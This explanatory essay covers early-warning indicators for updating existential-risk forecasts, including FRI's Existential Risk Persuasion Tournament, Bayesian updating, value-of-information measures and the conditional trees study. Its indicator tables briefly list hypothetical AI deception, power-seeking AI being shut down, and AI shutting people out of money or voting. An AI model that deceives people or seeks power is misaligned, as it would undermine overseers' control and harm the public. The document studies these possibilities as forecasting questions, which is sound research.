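# Using early-warning indicators such as training compute and arms-control status to update existential-risk forecasts

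## What is an early-warning indicator, and why do existential-risk forecasts need one?

Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and most forecasts of them look decades ahead. An early-warning indicator is something observable much sooner, usually within a few years, that should change the forecast. Candidates include the amount of computation used in the largest AI training run and the legal status of the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia.

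Forecasters need such indicators because they otherwise get no useful feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred days she can check whether it rained on about 70% of the days she gave that forecast. Someone who in 2022 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% has to wait 78 years for a single data point, and if humans do go extinct, no one will be alive to score the forecast. The delay is at least as bad for policymakers, who have to decide now how much to spend on prevention and have no track record by which to judge whose forecast to believe.

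### Ultimate questions and indicator questions

The ultimate question, written U, is whether the long-run outcome of interest will happen, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100. P(U) is the probability a forecaster gives that outcome. An indicator question, written c, resolves earlier, and its answer should change P(U). Each question has a resolution date, by which it must have an answer of yes, no or a number.

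For AI, a plausible c is the size of the largest training run by the end of some year in the near future, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, so a run far larger than a forecaster expected may mean that dangerous systems, if they are coming, are closer than she thought. For nuclear risk, U might be a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity before 2100, and c might be whether New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals, is in force on a given day. The treaty's term ended in February 2026, so c is now known, but it is much less clear how that should change a forecast of U.

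Both examples need a written rule for settling them before they can be forecasting questions. Forecasters call writing this rule operationalisation. "The largest training run" could mean the run that used the most arithmetic or the one that cost the most money, and these can be different runs when chips get cheaper. The rule also has to state whether an outside estimate counts when a company keeps its figures secret. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, but the treaty remained legally in force, so two honest forecasters could have disagreed that year about whether it was still working.

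Ultimate questions also need careful definitions. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who runs forecasting tournaments, said in Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode *#200* (2024) that his team spent about six months on the definitions for one tournament. In earlier writing on AI risk, they had found definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to AI causing human extinction. Two people who give probabilities of 5% and 50% may not actually disagree if their definitions differ that much.

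### Rigour against relevance

*Superforecasters*, the generalists with the best record in forecasting, earned that record on short-run questions. The term comes from the work of the political scientist Philip Tetlock. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts how Tetlock and Barbara Mellers took part in a four-year forecasting experiment that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. They recruited online volunteers, put the most accurate 2% in teams, and won easily. The questions, such as "who will win this foreign election?" or "what will gold cost?", were resolved within a year or two.

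In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a problem with applying this method to existential risk. Questions that resolve quickly are of debatable relevance, which is why critics have dismissed the early tournaments as trivial pursuits. The questions that clearly matter may take decades to resolve, and by then it may be too late to act on the answer. Karger and his co-authors call this the trade-off between rigour and relevance, where rigour means that anyone can check the answer against the facts.

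Both running examples can be measured promptly, but it is harder to tell how much they should change a forecast of existential risk. An analyst can estimate the size of a training run soon after it ends, but whether a large run leads to human extinction also depends on what the model can do, who deploys it and how well people defend themselves, none of which training compute measures. Forecasters can date the end of a treaty to the day, but that end might open an arms race or only make official a distrust they had already allowed for. Karger and colleagues ask how far nuclear war should rise or fall among the world's priorities if the United States, China and Russia signed an arms-control treaty, and they leave the question open.

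They propose combining two methods. The first uses early-warning indicators, preferably several at a time, that resolve objectively and each have their own plausible link to the long-run risk. The second is reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters predict the forecasts of other skilled forecasters. Organisers can score these predictions within days, even for a question about 2100, but forecasters then learn about other people's opinions rather than the world.

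Choosing indicators is hard because an informative question needs a possible answer that would change forecasters' minds and a fair chance of getting that answer. Karger and colleagues compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo with naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people. The attack would drastically raise anyone's estimate of the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.001%, so a forecaster who watches for it will almost certainly see nothing and learn almost nothing. The skirmishes are much more likely, between 1% and 10% in the paper's illustrative figures, but would barely change the long-run estimate. Good questions lie between these extremes, and finding them still takes judgement. Karger and colleagues concede that nobody has an objective way to check whether the people who nominate indicators are choosing well, and that nobody yet knows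 how fast the link between an early sign and a late outcome weakens.

### Is a short horizon worth having?

Karger and colleagues argue that existential-risk tournaments would be worth running even if they improved information only over a planning horizon of one to five years. One reason they give is economic modelling in which, across a wide range of simulated conditions, policymakers could use short-run forecasts in place of long-run ones with acceptable losses, provided they could still adjust their decisions as new data came in. If so, forecasters who revise quickly and often would help policymakers more than those who try to predict the world of 2100.

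Their other reason is the size of the stakes. In their worked example, biological threats have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity by 2100, and ordinary expert advice leads to a policy that cuts this to 8%. Better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy comparisons together cut it to 5.7%. Applied to a billion lives, the additional 2.3 percentage points would save 23 million lives in expectation. They acknowledge that the effect sizes are guesses. With stakes this large, almost any positive effect gives an impressive total, so the calculation is a reason to try the method but not evidence that it works. The argument from adjustment seems stronger, but it covers only decisions that people can still reverse and dangers that develop more slowly than people respond to them.

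How far ahead should a forecast look, then? Karger and colleagues propose a rough formula:

usefulness = accuracy × rapidity of delivery

Both factors run from 0 to 1. Accuracy falls the further ahead a forecast looks. A forecast t years ahead keeps a fraction d^√t of its short-run accuracy, where d is a number below 1 that sets the speed of the decay. "Rapidity of delivery" here means warning time, which grows with distance, steeply over the first several years and then more slowly. An accurate forecast that a solar storm will destroy everyone tomorrow is useless because it leaves no time to act.

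With d at 0.75, a forecast four years ahead keeps 56% of its short-run accuracy and a forecast 25 years ahead keeps 24%, and usefulness peaks at around five to ten years. With d at 0.9, the peak moves to between 20 and 40 years. These curves are hypothetical and nobody had fitted them to data, so the specific years deserve little weight. The general shape is more believable, and it implies that indicator questions need to be answered while there is still time to act.

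### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger and Tetlock soon tried out part of this programme in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which they run with Josh Rosenberg. The XPT was the first large attempt to ask the same people both short-run questions and ultimate questions about existential risk. Most of the direct evidence on early-warning indicators comes from FRI, the same group that proposed the method, and much of it comes from studies smaller than the XPT.

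The XPT's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related subjects. A post about the AI results that Hadshar wrote with FRI gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those figures must have been swapped, because the post also reports answers from 88 superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* counts 172 questions in the tournament, with resolution dates from 2024 to 2100. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, counts 59, probably because he treats a question with several dates as one. All participants forecast the existential risks themselves for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. One of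 these was about spending on computation for the largest AI experiment by 2024. Morris names it as an early-warning indicator for AI risk when setting out FRI's plans for further research.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update one last time. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons, and FRI paid bonuses to those who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. For dates after 2030, it used reciprocal scoring because it had no other way to reward accuracy in time.

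The table gives median estimates for 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) and the discussion beneath it, from Hadshar, and from Rodriguez and Harris. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. In rows that cover a single risk, except the last row, "experts" means specialists in that risk.

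| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

Experts and superforecasters agree almost exactly about asteroids and similar risks, where millions of years of data give everyone the same starting point. But the experts' estimate for AI extinction, which has no historical record, is about eight times the superforecasters'. This pattern counts against the idea that experts simply exaggerate every danger, though it does not show which group is right about AI.

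The absolute numbers are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, which is plausible, though nobody had measured it. The experts were also not a neutral sample of their professions, since 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

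FRI could not have avoided the long wait by asking the same question with an earlier date. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, and the median AI expert 0.02%. Both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive to 2030, so its survival will give them little reason to revise their forecasts for 2100, and will give an onlooker almost no new reason to trust one group over the other.

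Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuading others, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when the risk of an embarrassing result is far off. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If so, the lack of feedback also affects how people reason in the meantime.

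More mundane explanations also deserve some weight, since a livelier format might have changed more minds. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, former participants recalled spending 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, waiting more than a week for a reply, and arguing in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous users. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

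The first 38 shorter-run questions to resolve did not settle the matter either, because the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found no correlation between participants' accuracy on them and their views on long-run risk. An indicator can still be useful if its result bears directly on the risk, but forecasters need to know how strongly the two are connected. The XPT did not measure that connection for AI extinction. Hadshar notes that the tournament included no conditional questions about it, and FRI asked participants a few only in a survey afterwards. During the tournament, participants forecast both spending on the largest AI experiment and the chance of extinction, but nobody asked them how much a surprise in the first should change their forecast of the second.

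## How should the answer to one indicator change a long-run forecast?

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction caused by AI before 2100 a probability of 1%, and an indicator question then resolves yes. How far she should move depends on how much more probable that yes was in a world heading for extinction than in a world that is not. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns this into arithmetic:

odds of U after the answer = odds of U before the answer × likelihood ratio

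Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to U, the event that AI eventually causes extinction. The odds of U are P(U) divided by 1 − P(U), so hers are 1 to 99. Let c be a training run above some very large size by a certain date. If c happens, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio, which is P(c|U) divided by P(c|not U), where the bar means "given". If she thinks such a run is twice as probable if U is true as if it is false, the ratio is 2, her odds become 2 to 99, and her forecast rises to just under 2%. If she thinks the run is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and her forecast should stay at 1%, however impressive the run is.

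The rule is awkward to use directly, because few people have any feeling for how probable a large training run in 2028 would be given that humanity dies out in 2090. It is easier to follow the order of events. How likely is c, how likely would U be if c happened, and how likely would U be if it did not? The law of total probability ties those three answers to the overall forecast:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

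The relative risk, P(U|c) divided by P(U), is the factor by which a yes multiplies the estimate. In the example it is just under 2.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used this law to check whether people's forecasts were consistent. For this FRI project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 discussing whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The researchers asked for P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), then used the answers to calculate P(U|not c), which sometimes came out negative, an impossible value for a probability. Their example of the mistake is someone who gives a colleague a 1% chance of leaving work on time, a 10% chance of getting out of her meeting by 5:30, and a 50% chance of leaving on time if she does. The last two figures imply at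 least a 5% chance of leaving on time, which contradicts the 1%. After participants had a chance to revise their forecasts, only six of 647 sets were still incoherent.

An inconsistency between estimates can also be useful. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post that Rajashree Agrawal co-wrote, an expert first estimates P(U) at about 10%, then considers one related event and finds that her other answers imply 13%. The post treats the gap as something she has learned about her own view. That seems reasonable when the first number was a quick guess, though the 13% is only as reliable as the three guesses behind it.

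### Expected updates cancel out

The left-hand side of the law is the forecast she holds now. The right-hand side is the average of the forecasts she might hold after learning the answer, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Since the two sides are equal, the possible rises and falls in her forecast must cancel out when weighted by the same probabilities.

A rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way her forecast will move, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives two examples in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. It will rise by one percentage point if she is right and fall by 99 if she is wrong. He also imagines someone who gives GPT-6, which did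 not exist when he wrote, an 80% chance of being "scary smart". If she would put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 50% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it is not, she should put it at 42% now. Her forecast will probably rise by 8 points but may fall by 32, and these changes balance because 0.8 × 8 equals 0.2 × 32.

The same arithmetic applies to warning signs that usually don't appear. A forecaster who gives a warning sign a 10% chance of appearing by a certain date should expect, nine times out of ten, to be slightly less worried once that date passes. Because she expected most of these small reductions, a run of them doesn't show that the people who were never worried were right.

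A forecaster cannot consistently expect their own probability to rise on average as evidence arrives. Carlsmith noticed that he was making this mistake after publishing a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of survival once he saw such systems arrive. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

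One of the sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited applied the same reasoning to a much lower starting forecast, about one in a hundred million. On a call, this participant guessed that they had a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Since no expected fall offset the expected rise, the forecast had to be too low, and the participant raised it tenfold. They later raised it tenfold again, by their own account with very little logic behind the change.

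### A ceiling on updates

P(not c) × P(U|not c) cannot be negative. If it is dropped from the law of total probability, what remains is P(c) × P(U|c) ≤ P(U), or

P(U|c) ≤ P(U) / P(c)

The more likely an indicator is to resolve yes, the less a yes can raise the forecast. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a yes at 20% cannot go above 5% after a yes, whatever the indicator is about.

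The bound also limits the chance she can give to her estimate of U ever reaching 1%. Let c be the event that it does. Suppose she is at 0.1% now and trusts the judgement she will have if that happens. Then P(U|c) is at least 1%, so P(c) can be at most 0.1% divided by 1%, which is 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that their median sceptic was in this position, which is one reason no short-run question could be expected to move that group far. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) give the more extreme case of someone at one in a million, who must think there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning anything that raises his estimate to 0.1%.

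Carlsmith's general rule is that people should never assign more than a 1/x chance to their credence growing x-fold, and he uses it to test dismissive forecasts. For example, someone might keep her forecast below one in a thousand because the argument for catastrophe has not appeared in *Nature*. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that such a paper will appear, and it would raise her forecast above 1%, her forecast should already be above one in a thousand. The rule also applies to very high forecasts. A person who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe must give herself less than a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

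A reader commenting on the essay combined the limits on rises and falls for a forecaster who swings between 20% and 30%. When she is at 20%, she can give at most a two-thirds chance to reaching 30%, and when she is at 30%, at most a seven-eighths chance to falling back to 20%. The chance of ten full swings should therefore be below half a percent. Forecasters who keep swinging like this are probably reacting to mood or headlines.

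All of this assumes that the forecaster trusts her later judgment. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a fear of flying. She knows that she will think a crash far more likely once she is on board, but she should not raise her estimate in advance. Forecasters are also not obliged to stay below the ceiling. If a sceptic at 0.1% sees something that persuades her the risk is 10%, she should raise her forecast to 10% and accept that either something very surprising has happened or her old forecast was wrong.

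### How much is an answer worth?

*Value of information* (VOI) is a single number that combines how far each answer would move the forecast with how likely that answer is. Economists usually use the phrase for how much information improves a decision, but FRI's version measures only changes in belief.

It builds on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If her forecast moves from q to p, and p is right, her average gain in score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

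KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the average of this gain over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

An answer contributes nothing if it would leave the forecast unchanged, and very little if it would change the forecast only slightly, because for modest changes the divergence between the old and new forecasts grows roughly with the square of the change.

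No question can be worth more than learning U itself, and the value of that is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

H(U) = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Dividing VOI by H(U) gives the percentage of maximum VOI, or POM VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues offer two examples, chosen to match what the best available question was worth to a typical member of each camp. A concerned forecaster at 25% has a crux with a 20% chance of resolving yes, which would be good news: a yes takes her down to 6.2%, and a no takes her up to 29.7%. These fit together, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 is 25. With logarithms to base 10, the divergence after a yes is

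0.062 × log(0.062/0.25) + 0.938 × log(0.938/0.75) = 0.0536

and the same calculation gives 0.0025 after a no. Her VOI is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or 0.0127. The entropy at 25% is 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of what a perfect oracle would tell her.

The sceptic starts at 1%. Her crux also has a 20% chance of resolving yes, but a yes is bad news.

| Step | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
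| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of a yes | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast after a yes | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast after a no | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Divergence after a yes | 0.0536 | 0.0076 |
| Divergence after a no | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Maximum VOI (entropy of U) | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| POM VOI | 5.2% | 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster expects to learn more than five times as much as the sceptic in absolute terms, but the sceptic's crux resolves almost twice as large a share of her uncertainty. Both figures are correct, but the absolute one is small for every sceptic because she is already nearly sure of the answer. For a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1%, the maximum is 0.0034.

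Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But raw VOI is higher for the move from 15% to 18%, which has a divergence nearly nine times larger. The move from 0.1% to 0.2% scores higher only after each divergence is divided by the entropy, so comparisons between sceptics and worried forecasters depend heavily on whether a reader looks at the raw or the divided figure.

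The sceptic's POM VOI of 9.5% also requires a stronger belief than it seems to. To reach 3.37% after an event with a 20% chance, she must believe that about two thirds of the futures in which AI causes a catastrophe would show this sign first. The score is also sensitive to rounding. If she had said 4% instead of 3.37%, her POM VOI would have been 15%. At 5%, it would have reached the maximum, implying that catastrophe is impossible if the event doesn't happen. People who give quick forecasts tend to use round numbers, so small differences between low-probability forecasters' scores probably mean little.

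McCaslin and colleagues describe POM VOI as the share of the uncertainty about U that a question is expected to remove. A single answer can still increase uncertainty. When the sceptic's indicator resolves yes, she goes from 1% to 3.37%, and the entropy of U more than doubles. Her uncertainty falls on average because a no is more likely and moves her closer to zero. McCaslin and colleagues' technical appendix equates the divergence after a yes with a reduction in entropy, which is incorrect for that answer taken alone.

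### Why dramatic events can score badly

VOI multiplies the divergence after an answer by the probability of that answer, so it can quantify the contrast Karger and colleagues drew between an attack on Tokyo and a naval skirmish. Suppose the attack has a probability of 0.001% and would raise someone's estimate of nuclear extinction from 1% to 50%. Its POM VOI would be only about 0.03%, roughly 1/300 of the figure for the sceptic's crux in the table. A naval skirmish with a 10% probability that raised the same person's estimate from 1% to 1.1% would have an even lower POM VOI, about 0.01%.

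In the same paper, Karger and colleagues had proposed an earlier measure, the Evidence Ratio. It takes the gap between a group's average forecasts of U after a yes and after a no, and divides it by how widely the members' forecasts differ within each branch. A question scores well if the two answers lead to clearly different forecasts and forecasters agree about what each answer would mean. But the formula has no term for the chance of a yes, so the attack on Tokyo could get an excellent Evidence Ratio. VOI accounts for that chance but doesn't measure whether other people would draw the same conclusion.

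Low VOI is a poor reason to stop watching for an event. Rosenberg and colleagues keep a separate list of "red flags", events that would greatly raise the forecast if they happened, however unlikely they are. A smoke alarm in a well-built house has low VOI on any given night because it will almost certainly stay silent. It is still worth having, since it is cheap and the owner would act on it at once. VOI is more useful for deciding which questions forecasters should spend their limited time on.

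Inconsistent forecasts can also make the answer to an indicator look more informative than it is. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* computes VOI without first making the forecasts consistent, on the view that an indicator is informative if merely considering it changes someone's mind. For the expert whose first guess was 10% and whose considered view is 13%, this method gives the indicator about 1.4% of the maximum VOI even if the answer would make no difference to her forecast. She learned something by thinking about the indicator, but waiting for the question to resolve would teach her nothing more.

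### Would the answer bring two people closer?

An indicator may be informative to each of two people and still leave them as far apart as before. For this, FRI uses the *value of discrimination* (VOD). It measures the disagreement between Alice and Bob, D, by adding two divergences: what Alice would gain by adopting Bob's forecast if Bob is right, and what Bob would gain by adopting Alice's if she is. Then

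VOD = D now − (P(c) × D after a yes + P(not c) × D after a no)

Alice and Bob may also disagree about P(c), so the formula uses the geometric mean of their odds. If VOD is positive, they should expect to disagree less once the question resolves, and if it is negative, more. Dividing VOD by the current value of D gives the percentage of maximum VOD.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice gives a 1% chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100, and Bob gives a 40% chance. They disagree mainly about whether AI will cause explosive economic growth before 2030, which Alice considers 1% likely and Bob 44% likely. The compromise probability is about 8%. If the growth happened, both would raise their extinction forecasts to 90%. If it didn't, Alice would lower hers to about 0.1% and Bob would lower his to about 0.7%. Either answer would nearly eliminate their disagreement about extinction,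 and the VOD is 99.3% of its maximum.

Few real disagreements are so tidy. In a second example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 60% whether or not artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most tasks, arrives. Bob puts it at 1%, but would go to 60% if AGI arrived. If AGI arrives, they agree. If it doesn't, Bob drops to 0.4%, Alice stays at 60%, and they are further apart than when they started. The question still has a positive VOD, about 40% of the maximum, because the formula assumes a 50% chance that AGI arrives. That is the midpoint between Alice's 99% and Bob's 1%, but neither of them believes it. Bob is nearly certain that AGI won't arrive and that the answer will therefore widen the gap.

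Two forecasters can also converge without meeting in the middle. In the growth example, either Bob's forecast has to fall from 40% to below 1%, or Alice's has to rise from 1% to 90%.

### Causes and signs

"What is the probability of U if c happens?" can be read causally or evidentially. On the causal reading, the forecaster holds the rest of the world fixed and asks whether c itself would make U more likely. On the evidential reading, she asks what sort of world she is probably in if she learns that c has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a law regulating AI. The law might reduce the risk, but governments may pass it only because AI has become alarming, so a forecaster could reasonably become more worried on learning that it has passed.

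An example with invented numbers shows how far the readings can diverge. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI looks alarming by 2030. Without the law, the risk of catastrophe is 12% if AI looks alarming and 2% if it does not. The law cuts the risk by a quarter in either case, to 9% or 1.5%. Governments pass it with probability 80% if AI looks alarming and 10% if it does not. The overall risk is then about 3.5%, but it is 6.5% if the law passes. Passage raises the forecast even though the law reduces the risk in both cases, because governments are much more likely to pass it when AI looks alarming.

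Rosenberg and colleagues' question could be read causally or evidentially, and they judge from participants' explanations that most people read it evidentially. One worried participant said a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate to perhaps 25%, because it would mean humanity had already lived through the arrival of very powerful AI. This reasoning treats growth as evidence of lower risk, not as protection from AI. McCaslin and colleagues likewise did not require the links between their indicators and extinction to be causal.

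Forecasters should treat an early-warning indicator as evidence of risk, whether or not it causes the risk. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect a storm, though it does not cause the storm. It is a mistake to assume that controlling the indicator would therefore control the risk. If a forecaster raises her risk estimate after a very large training run, a government cannot infer from the increase how much a cap on training runs would improve safety. Part of the increase may reflect what the run revealed about demand, investment or technical progress that would continue under the cap.

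Karger and colleagues saw the same difficulty with a steep carbon tax, which could look useless in conditional forecasts if politicians adopt it only once Florida is under water. They propose forecasting what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged, and comparing that with a forecast for a world without it. This separates the policy's effect from the circumstances that usually lead governments to adopt it. But no government will adopt a policy overnight in an otherwise unchanged world, so nobody can check the forecast against what happened.

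## Which indicators do forecasters expect to move them most?

A forecaster can use VOI to rank any list of questions once she has supplied her probabilities, but someone has to think of the questions first. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a procedure for finding and rating questions, with extinction caused by AI before 2100 as U. They call it the conditional trees method, after the diagram each interview produces, which shows a chain of events at successive dates and the factor by which each event would multiply the forecast of extinction. Few other studies have ranked indicators this way, and the final ratings in this one come from 19 people.

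### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Three were superforecasters and 21 were experts, most of whom worked on AI safety or AI governance. The team found the experts through its funders and its own contacts, and the resulting group was more worried than the AI experts in the XPT. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, whereas the median AI expert in the XPT had said 3%. The team picked the three superforecasters partly to include people who thought the risk was low.

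Each interviewee first gave her P(U). She then brainstormed events that she thought were at least 10% likely to happen by an early date, usually 2030, and that would raise her forecast a lot. She picked the best one, added detail, and said what her forecast would be if it happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for one or two later dates, by default 2050 and 2070. Any interviewee whose idea became one of the highest-value questions would get $1,000.

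Even with the 10% floor, people tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones. The researchers suspect that their technique encouraged this. They also regret not asking how likely each event was, since the value of information (VOI) depends on that probability.

Question-writers on the team then turned the ideas into 75 forecasting questions. They tried to preserve the original ideas while adjusting thresholds so that neither answer was close to certain. For example, one expert had imagined a "warning shot", a harmful incident short of catastrophe, in which AI takes away many people's control over their own lives and the response is weak. The written question resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of five things in some country, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year or keeping 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.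 The question omits the weak response, which was half of the expert's idea.

Rating all 75 questions at 20 minutes each would have taken each person 25 hours, so eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk below 1%, made snap judgements of about one minute per question. No experts took part in this round. Instead, five teammates and collaborators who knew the experts' views ranked the questions on their behalf. The researchers kept 11 questions, mostly high scorers, plus two drawn at random from the bottom half to check the filter; these two are included in the 11. They then added two popular questions from a public forecasting site, for a total of 13.

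In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters answered all 13 questions, spending about 20 minutes on each. The eleven concerned experts had less time, so each answered three or six questions chosen at random, and only four to six experts rated each question. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. A later survey of seven of the superforecasters covered eight more platform questions and two interview questions that the filter had removed.

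### What the superforecasters valued

The table gives each question's share of the maximum VOI (POM VOI), averaged over the people who rated it. "Interview" questions came from the 24 interviews, and "platform" questions came from public forecasting sites. A dash means the experts did not rate the question.

| Question and resolution year | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
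| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual (2050) | Interview | 6.34% | – |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting or movement (2030) | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years (2030) | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an AI that seeks power (2050) | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap (2030) | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
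| A leading lab's AI deceives people (2030) | Interview | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI enters nuclear weapons control (2030) | Interview | 0.68% | – |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard, politicians pay little attention (2070) | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists (2070) | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved alignment (2027) | Platform | 0.28% | – |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test (2030) | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
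| AI matches graduate students in a broad exam (2040) | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| The United States limits computing capacity by law (2050) | Platform | 0.13% | – |
| AI buys goods and services on its own (2030) | Interview | 0.02% | 0.98% |
| AI makes a high-quality film (2028) | Platform | 0.00% | – |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster (2029) | Platform | 0.00% | – |

For both of the superforecasters' top questions, a yes would mean that AI had already done harm. They gave the million deaths only about a 6% chance, but on average a yes would multiply their forecast of extinction by 23. The film and chess questions are at the bottom of the ranking, presumably because a sceptic can expect AI to get better at both without becoming more worried that it will kill everyone.

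The pathogen question is unusual on the list because it does not mention AI. It asks whether a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists would agree that someone could eventually make an extinction-level pathogen for under $5 million. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that such questions do well because they leave out the disputed step of whether any human or machine would want to use the pathogen.

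Training compute hardly features. One interviewee proposed it, and the written question asked whether the most expensive training run would reach 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2030, with a second condition about algorithmic progress. The question did not pass the filter, so nobody gave it a considered rating. The most closely related questions in the table are about deep-learning revenue, which ranked third, and legal limits on computing capacity, which ranked close to last. There is no question about nuclear treaties, and the closest one is about AI in nuclear weapons control.

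### What the experts valued

The concerned experts cared most about alignment, meaning whether an AI system reliably pursues what its makers intend. Fifteen of the 21 interviewed experts had named some indicator of alignment, and the two highest-scoring questions in the experts' survey were about it. The superforecasters rated those two questions at around half a percent or less. The experts also found questions resolving after 2030 much more informative than earlier ones.

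The two groups disagreed about the direction of the update for the top question, whether the world will still lack aligned AGI by 2070. A yes would multiply the experts' forecasts by 1.5 on average and the superforecasters' by 0.8. The question resolves yes if AGI exists but is not aligned, and also if nobody has built AGI. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters had the second case in mind, the less dangerous of the two.

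*All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post about this style of research, argues that asking people who disagree the same list of conditional questions can miss the reason they disagree, because they divide the possibilities up differently. It suggests borrowing the other person's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This seems well suited to the AGI question. It is hard to tell from the superforecasters' 0.37% how much they would learn from an alignment failure in a world with AGI, because nobody asked them that separately.

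Despite their differences, both groups ranked the questions about shutting down a power-seeking AI and about AI shutting people out of money or voting in the upper half of their lists, and considered the Turing test uninformative. Rosenberg and colleagues' eight-week discussion, a sister project at FRI, showed a similar split. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried side's most informative questions tended to concern alignment, while the sceptics' tended to concern lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. But the eight superforecasters in the conditional trees study had also taken part in that project, so the similarity partly reflects the same people repeating their opinions.

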